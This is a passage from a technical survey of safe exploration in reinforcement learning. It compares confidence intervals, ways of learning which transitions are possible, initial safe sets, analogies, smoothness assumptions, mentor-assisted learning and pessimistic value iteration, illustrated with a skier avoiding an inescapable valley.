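| Updates after every sample, Hoeffding intervals, failure probability halved at each check | 2.7 |
| Updates after every sample, test of the whole distribution | 1.3 |

The paper's main claim is that its implementation needs 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art, but according to the scores, the best single new method needs about 38 times fewer. Most of that reduction comes from updating after every sample, which cuts the number of samples about eightfold even with the same Hoeffding intervals. Kueffner and colleagues suggest that this works because up-to-date estimates direct the sampling to where it is most useful. Replacing the Hoeffding intervals with the sharper test only halves the number.

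These programs are given the possible transitions in advance, may return to the start at any time, and can explore unsafe states freely. An agent that must stay safe can use the same confidence sequences, but it will probably not achieve the same savings because it cannot always sample where more data would most improve the estimates.

### Sharper intervals

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded quantity, so it doesn't exploit the fact that an outcome either occurs or does not. For a single transition probability, it gives the interval $k/n \pm \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, which has the same width whether the outcome is common or rare. With only two possible next states, the L1 bound reduces to this interval.

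*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares it with two intervals designed for counts. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every probability under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low, allowing a failure probability of $\delta/2$ on each side. The Wilson score interval uses the normal approximation, with a correction that keeps its failure probability within $\delta$.

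In Meggendorfer and colleagues' benchmark models, estimating every transition probability to a given precision took between 1.20 and 1.44 times as many samples with Hoeffding's inequality as with either alternative. By their formula for the Wilson interval, the ratio depends on the permitted failure probability $\delta$. It is about 2.2 for $\delta = 0.1$ but only 1.21 for $\delta = 10^{-6}$, and it approaches 1 as $\delta$ goes to zero. An agent that divides its failure probability among millions of bounds therefore gains little by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Wilson interval.

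But those figures are for the worst case, in which the outcome occurs half of the time. Dangerous outcomes are usually rare, and for rare outcomes the choice of interval matters a great deal. Suppose an outcome has never occurred in any of the agent's tries, and the agent wants to show, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that the outcome's probability is below 1%. It needs about 72,500 tries with Hoeffding's inequality and 1,444 with the Clopper-Pearson interval.

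Meggendorfer and colleagues also saved samples by estimating only the probabilities that matter. Using the independence between state-action pairs instead of the union bound saved at most about 1% of samples, and merging chains of states saved up to half. When they needed only the probability of reaching a particular goal, all their improvements together cut the number of samples by a factor of 2 to 134.

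An *end component* is essentially what Roderick and colleagues call a communicating set. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that changing the transition probabilities inside an end component does not alter the chance of reaching a goal from any state, as long as each state-action pair keeps the same support, meaning the same set of possible next states. Whether a set is closed also depends only on the supports. So for lasting safety and eventual return, the agent needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely each one is.

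### Outcomes never observed

Observing a transition once proves that it is possible, but an agent cannot prove that a transition is impossible, however many samples it collects. Without further assumptions, the agent cannot even conclude this with high confidence.

Two environments differ only in the unmarked run. In the first, the run always ends at the base. In the second, it ends in the valley with probability $q$. Suppose that in the first environment, with probability at least $1-\beta$, a learning rule declares the run safe forever within $N$ trips. In the second environment, those $N$ trips all end at the base with probability at least $1-Nq$, and the rule then has the same data as in the first. It therefore wrongly declares the run safe with probability at least $1-\beta-Nq$.

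Because $q$ can be arbitrarily small, the rule must have $1-\beta \le \delta$ to keep the failure probability within $\delta$ in every environment. This means it can classify a perfectly safe run as safe with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the skier would have to avoid the harmless run at least 95% of the time, however many samples were available.

Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the point with a coin. The probability of *eventually* tossing heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, and no finite series of tails can distinguish these cases. They conclude that guarantees about reaching a goal over unlimited time are impossible in general without knowledge of the supports or a lower limit on the transition probabilities. The obstacle also affects goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid the valley" or "keep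 returning to the base". A method that could learn to meet every such requirement would also have to solve the skier's problem.

Small probabilities do little harm over a limited time or when the future is discounted, so the agent can do without such knowledge in these cases. If the probability of entering the valley is at most 1 in 100,000 per trip, the risk over 1,000 further trips is below 1%. But showing with 95% confidence that the probability is this low takes about 300,000 trips without entering the valley, which is 300 times as many as the skier plans to make.

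For unlimited time, researchers add one of several assumptions:

- **The agent knows every support.** A designer may know that a valve can only open, close or stick, without knowing how often it sticks.
- **The agent knows how many next states each pair has.** It then knows when it has seen them all. Until then, it knows that something is missing but not whether the missing outcome is dangerous.
- **The agent knows a minimum transition probability $\tau$.** Every transition has a probability of either zero or at least $\tau$.

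Some authors assume instead that every state stays reachable whatever the agent does, which removes the traps, or that the agent knows how long the starting state noticeably affects later states. Kueffner and colleagues reject the second assumption for their purposes because that time is as hard to compute as the answer.

Ashok and colleagues measured how much information about the supports helps. They ran one program on 16 benchmark problems, giving it either only a minimum transition probability or also the number of next states for each state-action pair. With both, the program narrowed the probability of reaching the goal to an interval of width less than 0.1 within six minutes on 14 problems. With only the minimum probability, it did so on 6 problems in half an hour. On a 2,954-state model of a wireless network, the program found the exact answer when given both, but was left with an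 interval of width 0.87 when given only the minimum probability.

In 2019, even the weaker version was a great improvement on an earlier algorithm that also relied on a minimum probability. That algorithm needed about $10^{338}$ steps before its first update on a 272-state model. Faster methods have since appeared.

A belief can take the place of $\tau$, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's framework, but only if it gives some probability to the risk being exactly zero. Suppose the skier initially considers all valley probabilities from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $n$ clean trips, the probability that the next $h$ will also be clean is $(n+1)/(n+h+1)$, which falls toward zero as $h$ grows. If the skier instead gives a 50% probability to the run being harmless and spreads the rest evenly, 98 clean trips raise that 50% to 99%, but this result depends on the initial 50%. Meggendorfer and colleagues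 avoid intervals based on such beliefs because they see no way to justify the starting belief for systems in general.

### Ruling out an outcome with a known τ

A finite environment always has a smallest non-zero transition probability. Roderick and colleagues assume that the agent *knows* a lower bound $\tau$ on it. They consider this assumption necessary for their strict form of safety, which depends on knowing the supports.

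Under their rule for unseen outcomes, the agent concludes that a transition is impossible if its estimated probability is zero and the confidence radius is below $\tau$. If the transition were possible, its true probability would be at least $\tau$, so the true distribution would lie outside the radius. For samples of the pair itself, a radius below $2\tau$ would be enough, because an estimate that gives too little probability to one outcome must give equally too much to the others.

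ASE adds a pair to its safe set only when the radius is below the stricter threshold of $\tau/2$, which allows for error in the evidence the agent transfers from similar actions. The agent does not have to learn the boundary of its initial safe set this way, because ASE discards any model in which an action in that set could take the agent out of it.

The L1 bound is an expensive way to establish a support. An outcome with a probability of at least $\tau$ fails to appear in $n$ tries with probability at most $(1-\tau)^n$, which is less than $e^{-n\tau}$. With at most $|S|$ outcomes to consider, the agent has seen all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

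$$n \ge \frac{\ln(|S|/\delta)}{\tau} .$$

Ashok and colleagues use a still simpler test when they ask whether any action that seems to stay within a set could leave it. If a pair has an exit from the set, the agent misses it in $n$ tries with probability at most $(1-\tau)^n$, so $n \ge \ln\delta/\ln(1-\tau)$ tries are enough. This saves the factor $|S|$, provided the agent chooses the set before it looks at the samples. For 10 states and a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per pair, the tests require roughly these numbers of samples:

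| Test | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.01$ | $\tau = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 radius below $\tau/2$ | 16,600 | 1.66 million | 166 million |
| L1 radius below $2\tau$ | 1,040 | 104,000 | 10.4 million |
| Every outcome has appeared | 161 | 1,612 | 16,100 |
| No exit from a set chosen beforehand | 132 | 1,375 | 13,800 |

The sample counts in the first two rows grow with $1/\tau^2$ and those in the last two with $1/\tau$. The L1 tests require estimating probabilities. The error of an observed frequency shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to the size of $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ samples. The other tests only require seeing an outcome once. An outcome with probability $\tau$ appears once in $1/\tau$ tries on average, so the agent is very unlikely to miss it over a fixed multiple of that many tries.

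Kueffner and colleagues describe another way to learn a support. The agent computes a lower bound on the probability of each outcome it has seen, and stops when these bounds add up to at least $1-\tau$, because too little probability then remains for another outcome. This method is easy to implement, but it again measures probabilities. With two equally likely outcomes, $\tau = 0.01$, and a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ for each bound, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 276,000 samples, although the agent has probably seen both outcomes within the first ten.

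Safety is not the only reason to collect samples. ASE must also earn nearly as much as the safe-optimal policy, and for that it needs the probabilities themselves. Theorem 1 of Roderick and colleagues requires $m$ to grow at least in proportion to $|S|/\tilde\epsilon^2$, where

$$\tilde\epsilon = \min\big(\tau,\ \epsilon(1-\gamma)^2,\ 1/H^2\big)$$

and $H$ is a planning horizon. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $H$ is at least about 690, so $1/H^2$ is about two in a million and $\tau$ hardly matters. Ignoring constant factors, 10 states and 4 actions then give an $m$ of several trillion visits per pair. Roderick and colleagues stress that their bound is not meant to be tight. The safety test is the cheaper part of the guarantee, even in its $1/\tau^2$ form.

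### Choosing τ

Ashok and colleagues consider a known minimum probability a fairly light assumption in many realistic settings. For chemical reactions, limits on the rates are typically known. When engineers have described a system in a modelling language, they can usually read a suitable $\tau$ from the description without building the full set of states, although someone must already know a lot about the system to describe it this way.

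Lower limits on transition probabilities are harder to set for error rates. Kueffner and colleagues quote earlier work observing that such a limit is not easy to give when uncertain forces govern the probabilities, although the set of possible transitions, called the support, may be well known. For example, a designer may know that a sensor can fail but not whether it fails once in a thousand readings or once in a billion. Assuming a known support is then more realistic than assuming a known lower limit.

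The designer's choice of states also limits $\tau$. If an action can end in any of 1,000 states, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less, so $\tau$ cannot be higher than that. A more detailed model, such as a finer grid of landing positions for a helicopter, therefore has more pairs to sample and needs more samples for each. For a one in a billion chance of a crash, $\tau$ would have to be $10^{-9}$, and even the test that waits for every outcome would take 16 billion samples with 10 states.

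If $\tau$ is lower than necessary, the guarantee still holds and the agent only collects more samples, but if $\tau$ is too high, the guarantee is lost. Suppose the designer sets $\tau = 0.1$ and intends to allow a failure probability of one in a million, but the unmarked run ends in the valley with probability one in 100. There is about a 20% chance that the first 161 trips all avoid the valley, in which case the skier wrongly concludes that the run can never end there. If the true probability is one in 1,000, the chance of this error is about 85%.

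The larger sample that ASE requires gives some protection against this mistake. At $\tau = 0.1$, it requires 16,600 samples, and the probability that a one in 1,000 outcome never appears in them is only about one in 16 million. A one in 10,000 outcome would still be missed 19% of the time. So part of the extra sampling that seems wasted under the L1 bound is useful if the designer isn't sure of $\tau$. The designer can get the same protection more explicitly by choosing a lower $\tau$ and using the test that needs fewer samples.

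The agent can sometimes discover that $\tau$ is too high. If it assumes $\tau = 0.1$ and then ends up in some state exactly once in 1,000 tries, that transition is possible and almost certainly has a probability far below 0.1. The agent should then withdraw every conclusion based on this value of $\tau$, including those about other actions. But this check works only for outcomes that have occurred, and if the outcome is a trap, its first occurrence may be the accident the agent was supposed to avoid.

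## How an agent can learn about an action before trying it

Suppose a lift takes the skier to the top of an unfamiliar mountain with only two ways down, both unmarked runs. One always ends at the base and the other always ends in a valley without a lift, but the skier can't see any difference between them. Confidence bounds don't help, because the skier has no samples of either run and may be stranded in the valley after trying one.

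A second mountain could be the mirror image of the first and still match everything the skier has seen. Any rule for choosing a run therefore takes the left one with the same probability $q$ on both mountains. It strands the skier with probability $q$ on one mountain and $1-q$ on the other, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. Neither choosing at random nor computing for longer can bring both below 1/2, because this is true of every possible rule, even one that takes unlimited time to evaluate. With ten independent choices like this in a row, no rule can guarantee more than a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through them all.

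*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most learning theory avoids it by assuming that every error is recoverable or, as in PAC-MDP, by judging the agent only on what it can still achieve. An agent that must avoid traps needs outside information. A designer can supply it beforehand as an initial safe set, analogies or a rule about smoothness, or a person can supply it on request while the agent acts.

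### An initial safe set

The skier could refuse both runs, but only if the skier knows that waiting at the top is safe. Roderick and colleagues conclude that without some prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee that even the first step is safe. They therefore give ASE an initial set $Z_0$, within which it can act safely forever.

How much this set has to contain depends on the algorithm. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, needs only one safe state, provided some action leads from that state back to itself. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) also require the agent to know, for any two states in the set, a list of actions that takes it from one to the other. For a quadrotor, they suggest a set of hovering states.

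An initial safe set gives the agent a safe first action, but the agent still doesn't know which actions outside the set are safe. A skier who has ridden the lift and skied the groomed run ten thousand times still has no information about the unmarked run. To leave the set safely, the agent needs some link between the actions inside it and those outside, so that practising the first gives information about the second. The set therefore has to allow practice as well as safe waiting, and a single safe state rarely allows much practice.

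If the designer is wrong about the set, practice becomes dangerous. Suppose the designer overlooked a 1 in 1,000 chance that a skier on the groomed run ends up in the valley. A skier who practises there 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting stranded. The failure probability $\delta$ covers only misleading samples, and ASE cannot correct the mistake because it never removes a pair from its safe set.

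### Analogies

In 1974 Philippe Petit walked a tightrope between two thousand-foot buildings. Roderick and colleagues observe that anyone planning such a walk would first practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground. Their *analogies* are a formal version of this idea. For a target pair $(s,a)$ that the agent wants to learn about and a source pair $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ that it can try safely, the designer supplies two things. A mapping $\alpha$ matches each outcome $s'$ of the target with an outcome $\alpha(s')$ of the source, and a number $\Delta$ limits how far the matched probabilities can differ:

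$$\sum_{s' \in S} \big|\, T(s,a,s') - T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s')) \,\big| \ \le\ \Delta .$$

In the tightrope example, a state consists of a rope and a position on it. The mapping matches each position on the real rope with the same position on the practice rope. If a step changes the walker's position in the same way on both ropes, $\Delta = 0$. Without the mapping, the L1 distance between the two steps would be 2, the largest possible, because a step on one rope never ends on the other.

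An agent can use an analogy to predict how the environment will respond to an action, but not how dangerous the result will be. For example, a tightrope walker can learn on a practice rope which movements can end in a fall, but has to learn from the known rewards that a fall from the real rope is fatal.

The agent estimates the target's probabilities by taking the source's observed frequencies $\hat T$ and relabelling the outcomes. The triangle inequality limits the error of this estimate:

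$$\sum_{s'} \big| T(s,a,s') - \hat T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s')) \big| \le \sum_{s'} \big| T(s,a,s') - T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s')) \big| + \sum_{s'} \big| T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s')) - \hat T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s')) \big| .$$

The first sum on the right is at most $\Delta$. The second is at most the source's confidence radius, as long as $\alpha$ does not match two target outcomes with the same source outcome. The transferred radius is therefore the source radius plus $\Delta$. For each pair, ASE uses the smaller of the radius from the pair's own samples and the best transferred radius.

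More practice shrinks the source radius but does not change $\Delta$. Suppose there are 10 states, the known minimum transition probability $\tau$ is 0.1, and $\delta_T = 10^{-6}$. ASE accepts a pair when its total radius, the source radius plus $\Delta$, is below $\tau/2 = 0.05$. This takes about 16,600 samples if the dynamics are identical, 66,400 if $\Delta = 0.025$, and 415,000 if $\Delta = 0.04$. If $\Delta$ is 0.05 or more, ASE cannot accept the pair however many samples it collects.

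Transferring the support takes far fewer practice tries. Because $\tau$ applies to both the source and the target, matched probabilities that differ by less than $\tau$ are either both zero or both positive, so the target can reach exactly those states whose counterparts the source can reach. Any $\Delta$ below 0.1 therefore suffices, and 161 practice tries are enough to see every outcome at the same failure probability. ASE needs far more tries because it tests the L1 radius instead.

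A single good analogy is not enough, because the agent also has to know how to get back. Roderick and colleagues assume that it can always learn this. For any safe set that contains $Z_0$, and any action at its edge that belongs to $Z_{\text{safe}}$, they require a way back on which every pair outside the set has a counterpart inside it with $\Delta \le \tau/4$. A practice rope meets this condition because the walker can use it to practise crossing, turning round and coming back.

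They admit that the assumption may seem stringent, but they need it for near-optimality, not for safety. The safe-optimal policy may use any part of $Z_{\text{safe}}$, so the agent must be able to extend its set to cover all of $Z_{\text{safe}}$. If the assumption fails, the agent stays safe but may act sub-optimally forever. Overstating $\Delta$ can also lead to sub-optimal behavior.

Understating $\Delta$ is much worse. Suppose wind sways the real rope but does not reach the practice rope, where the walker collects every sample. More samples then make the walker more confident in a wrong prediction, and no amount of practice can reveal the error.

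In the experiments, Roderick and colleagues wrote the analogies themselves. In the platform game, two actions counted as analogous if their states matched in everything except horizontal position and were on the same surface (sand, ice or concrete). In the grid, the states had to be close together. None of the agents that kept to the certified set entered an unsafe state. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its analogies are right, but the experimenters had built both worlds and knew which states behaved alike.

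### Smoothness

A designer can assume in general that similar situations have similar results, instead of comparing individual actions. Lipschitz continuity makes this assumption precise. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if its results for any two inputs a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Ld$. A belief that links the unknowns of different states, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's framework, can serve the same purpose.

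SafeMDP applies this rule to safety. The transitions are deterministic and the agent knows where every action leads, but it does not know each state's safety value $r(s)$, which must never fall below a threshold $h$. It can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits.

To extend these measurements to other states, SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a *kernel*, which specifies how closely the values at any two states are related, so a measurement in one place also narrows the range of likely values nearby. If the lower end of that range is $l(s')$ at a state $s'$ in the current safe set, another state $s$ meets the safety condition when

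$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h .$$

For example, if the lower end is 3 units above the threshold and $L$ is half a unit per metre, every state within 6 metres meets the condition. The agent must also be able to get there and back through states that meet it.

Besides staying safe, SafeMDP eventually finds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state that an agent could certify as safe from measurements of a given accuracy. Both guarantees require the designer to supply the kernel, the Lipschitz constant and a bound $B$ on how irregular the true safety function is relative to the kernel. If the kernel implies a smoother environment than the real one, the ranges are too narrow and the agent may enter an unsafe state that it has certified as safe.

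SafeMDP's inventors tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover failed on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, so they set the limit at 25. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit attempted an unsafe climb.

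But the inventors had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration, which is not an option for a rover on ground nobody has seen. They also used much narrower ranges than their theorem requires. The theorem sets the half-width to $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, where

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

and $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ measurements could reveal about the safety function. With $\delta = 0.05$, the factor multiplying $\gamma_t$ is already about 8,000 at the first measurement. The experiment used $\beta_t = 2$ throughout, or about 1.4 standard deviations. If the Gaussian process is the right model, the true value at a given state then lies below the range about 8% of the time. So the good result on this terrain does not test the theorem's guarantee.

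Bıyık and colleagues apply smoothness to the transitions themselves. Their agent doesn't know where an untried action leads, but it knows that every action has a single fixed outcome. It also knows two Lipschitz constants, $L_s$ for changes in the state and $L_a$ for changes in the action. If action $a'$ in state $s'$ led to $s''$, then action $a$ in state $s$ must lead to somewhere within a distance of

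$$L_s\, d(s',s) + L_a\, d(a',a)$$

from $s''$. Every past observation gives such a ball, and the outcome has to lie in all of them at once.

For instance, a rover on a straight track has driven forward from the 10-metre mark to 12 and from the 11-metre mark to 13. With $L_s = 1$, driving forward from 10.5 must end within half a metre of both 12 and 13, so it must end at 12.5. With $L_s = 2$, it could end anywhere from 12 to 13. The rover may still drive if it knows that it can return from everywhere in that range. Overestimating $L_s$ therefore preserves the guarantee but makes the agent more cautious.

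With $L_s = 0.8$, the two balls don't overlap, which proves that the constant is too low. An agent can therefore detect some underestimates from safe experience, but it will miss those that matter only in places it has not visited, such as the edge of a cliff, where moving the starting point by a centimetre can change the outcome completely. Bıyık and colleagues call their conditions mild and say that most domains naturally satisfy them. That seems too optimistic for safety problems, since traps often begin where the environment stops being smooth.

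If the constants are right, safety is certain. Determinism makes this possible because each action has a single outcome, and the agent only has to show that this unknown outcome is in the safe set. It does not need to predict the outcome exactly if it can confine it to a region that is entirely safe.

A random action can have several outcomes, and smoothness alone doesn't exclude the rare ones. Suppose the unmarked run never ends in the valley from one starting point, and moving the start by a metre changes the distribution of outcomes by at most 0.01 in L1 distance. From the new starting point, the run could still end in the valley with probability 0.005. The agent can exclude this only if it knows a $\tau$ above 0.005, in which case the smoothness rule works as an analogy with $\Delta = 0.01$.

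Randomness is easier to handle if the designer can bound its size. If wind never moves a quadrotor more than 2 metres from where it would otherwise land, the agent can add 4 metres to the radius of each ball, 2 for wind during the earlier flight and 2 for wind during the next. It can then use the deterministic method without knowing how likely any gust is.

### Asking for help

A designer can provide a mentor instead of trying to anticipate every danger. The mentor is a supervisor, such as a doctor overseeing an AI surgeon or a backup driver in an autonomous car, who shows the agent on request what to do in its current state. The agent should not depend on the mentor forever, so the proportion of steps on which it asks for help should fall towards zero as the planned run gets longer.

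*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) begins with a task where the agent faces a series of situations and needs only to avoid catastrophe. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step. The agent never observes those probabilities and learns only from the answers of a mentor it can ask for help. Its *regret* is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

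They assume *local generalization*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. If $\mu(x,y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\big|\, \mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x')) \,\big| \ \le\ L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

This assumption is not enough by itself. The 2024 paper proves that if the share of time steps on which an agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

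The proof divides the possible situations, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other has a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections without a pattern, so an answer about one section doesn't help in another. With $L = 1$, a million steps and 10,000 sections, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. But an agent that asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and its probability of getting through all million steps safely is only about 1 in 80,000.

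The mentor's behaviour therefore has to follow some pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies $\Pi$ containing the mentor's, and that the class is not too flexible. They consider two versions of this condition:

- **The class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are smooth.** With two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of actions. Policies of the form "turn back if the wind exceeds a certain speed" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them turns back in a light wind and carries on in a stronger one. Smooth means that no group of situations is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution.
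- **The class has a finite Littlestone dimension.** This is a stricter measure, for situations that an adversary may choose in response to the agent. Even the wind policies fail it if the wind speed can take any value in an interval.

The smoothness condition is restrictive for deterministic environments, where every action has a single certain outcome. Such an environment can satisfy the condition only if the agent can end up in at most $1/\sigma$ different states. A larger deterministic environment therefore needs a class with a finite Littlestone dimension.

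The algorithm has two parts. One predicts the mentor's action using a standard learning method, which it updates with the mentor's answers to questions the agent asks at random times. The other searches the agent's memory for a situation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one where the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds one, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The memory is empty at the start, so the agent always asks before its first action.

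The prediction method keeps the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. The mentor chose the same action in a situation at most $\varepsilon$ away, so by local generalization each wrong action adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$. With a suitable choice of $\varepsilon$, the extra risk per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows as the planned run gets longer, so the total extra risk goes to zero, not just the average per step.

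The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with traps, given one attempt and no resets. Plaut and colleagues answered yes in 2025, even for infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting state. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore loses reward on every later step. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities. If states are points in $n$ dimensions and the planned run lasts $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

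$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} ,$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on $L$, $\sigma$, the class of policies and how widely the states are spread.

The proof reuses the bound on catastrophes. Each time the agent departs from the mentor's action, it slightly changes the probabilities of the states it may visit next. The bound limits the sum of these changes to some small $R$, so at any later time the agent's chance of being in a trap is at most $R$ above the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss over $T$ steps is at most about $TR$, and $R$ goes to zero as $T$ grows.

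Because the exponent is below 1, both averages per step approach zero, but this may take extremely long. Ignoring the other factors, the agent asks questions on about 3% of the steps in a million-step run in one dimension, and on about 53% in ten dimensions. The share falls to 1% after $10^8$ steps in one dimension and $10^{44}$ in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples, which could considerably reduce the number of questions.

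Two earlier papers also obtained reward guarantees in environments with traps by using outside help. According to Plaut and colleagues, Maillard and co-authors and Kosoy (2019) assume a finite number of states, so an agent could ask about every state given enough time. Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The 2025 guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor never takes the unmarked run, an agent that learns the mentor's policy well will avoid it too, even if the run is harmless.

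The mentor must follow a consistent policy, handle every state the agent may reach and answer before the agent has to act. The mentor doesn't need to know any transition probabilities, explain an answer or act optimally. The agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, so a reckless mentor offers little protection. The 2024 paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to attempt the application.

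The agent does not need an initial safe set or the value of $L$, but it must know the class of policies and measure distances between states correctly. In effect, it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. In their example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance measure must treat the two as far apart. Otherwise the agent will not ask when it should.

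### What each kind of knowledge demands

| Kind of knowledge | What the designer must provide | Can safe experience reveal a dangerous error? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safe set | Actions that the agent can repeat forever without harm | Rarely, since the first sign may be an accident |
| Analogies | Matched outcomes and a distance $\Delta$ for each useful comparison | No, if every sample comes from the source |
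| Smoothness | A kernel or Lipschitz constants that hold everywhere | Sometimes, if nearby observations conflict |
| Mentor | A competent supervisor, a class of policies and a measure of distance | Partly, since the mentor's answers may fit no policy in the class |

Analogies are the most flexible of these because they can match individual outcomes of random actions, but they also require the most detail. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, there are about 8 million possible comparisons, so in practice the designer has to write a general rule for them, as Roderick and colleagues did for their game. A smoothness assumption needs only a few constants, but they have to hold even where the environment changes most abruptly. A constant large enough for a cliff edge makes the agent more cautious than necessary on level ground.

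With a mentor, the designer needs to know less in advance, but the mentor has to work during the run. The guarantee is also weaker than ASE's. ASE's designer chooses $\delta$, which covers a run of any length, whereas a mentored agent's extra risk depends on the planned length of the run and on constants that may be unknown. A mentor is probably the easiest of these to provide for a short task that a skilled person can supervise. If a machine has to work alone for years, the designer has little choice but to supply reliable knowledge beforehand.

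People also learn caution from mistakes they survive. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who is more careful about food safety after serious food poisoning. They suggest this as a possible way to learn cautiously without a mentor, but their model doesn't include it. A guarantee based on such experience would need its own assumption, for example that fatal mistakes resemble milder ones closely enough for the agent to recognise them in time.

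## Planning with independent bounds on each action

Samples and analogies give the agent an estimated next-state distribution and a confidence radius for every state-action pair, which it must use to plan. Planning takes little more computation than it would with known probabilities if the possible distributions for each pair are independent of those for every other pair. If they are linked, even computing how badly a fixed policy could perform may take too long.

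### Optimistic and pessimistic value iteration

An agent that knows the transition probabilities can find the best policy by value iteration. It starts with any guess at the value of each state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and uses the results as its next guesses. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by $\gamma$ or less, so the guesses approach the true values.

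With a model set, the agent must also choose a distribution for each state-action pair in every round. Let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ be the set of next-state distributions within the confidence radius. As in MBIE, an optimistic agent uses the best of them and solves

$$V^+(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V^+(s') \Big],$$

whereas a pessimistic agent uses the worst:

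$$V^-(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V^-(s') \Big].$$

If the model set contains the true model, no policy has a value above $V^+$, and the pessimistic agent's policy has a value of at least $V^-$. So if the confidence bounds all hold simultaneously with probability $1-\delta$, the pessimistic agent's policy achieves at least $V^-$ with at least that probability.

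Both versions converge as fast as ordinary value iteration. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a bound on the number of rounds the pessimistic version needs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and initial guesses of zero, 691 rounds are enough to compute every value to within 0.1. A policy based on those values could still earn almost 20 less total discounted reward than the best policy, out of a possible 100, because it may repeat a slightly wrong choice at every step. Guaranteeing a policy within 0.1 of the best takes 1,220 rounds.

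The pessimistic equation uses the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately. This gives the right answer only if some single model in the set contains all those worst distributions, as is always the case in a rectangular set. Grand-Clément explains this by imagining an opponent who chooses the transition probabilities to minimize the agent's reward. In a rectangular set, the opponent's choice for one pair never restricts its choice for another, just as an agent's action in one state doesn't restrict its actions elsewhere. For a fixed policy, the opponent therefore faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are distributions. An optimistic agent can instead treat the choice of distribution as part of its own action.

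*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that planning with a rectangular set takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the number of digits of accuracy and the length of the set's description. This requires a fast way to find the worst distribution for each state-action pair, which is easy for an L1 bound.

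### Finding the best and worst distributions

Suppose an action has three possible next states with current values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the agent estimates their probabilities as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With a radius of 0.2, the agent may move 0.1 of probability from one state to another, since this changes two probabilities by 0.1 each.

| Planning | Distribution | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| With the estimate | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.8 |
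| Optimistic | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.9 |
| Pessimistic | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.7 |

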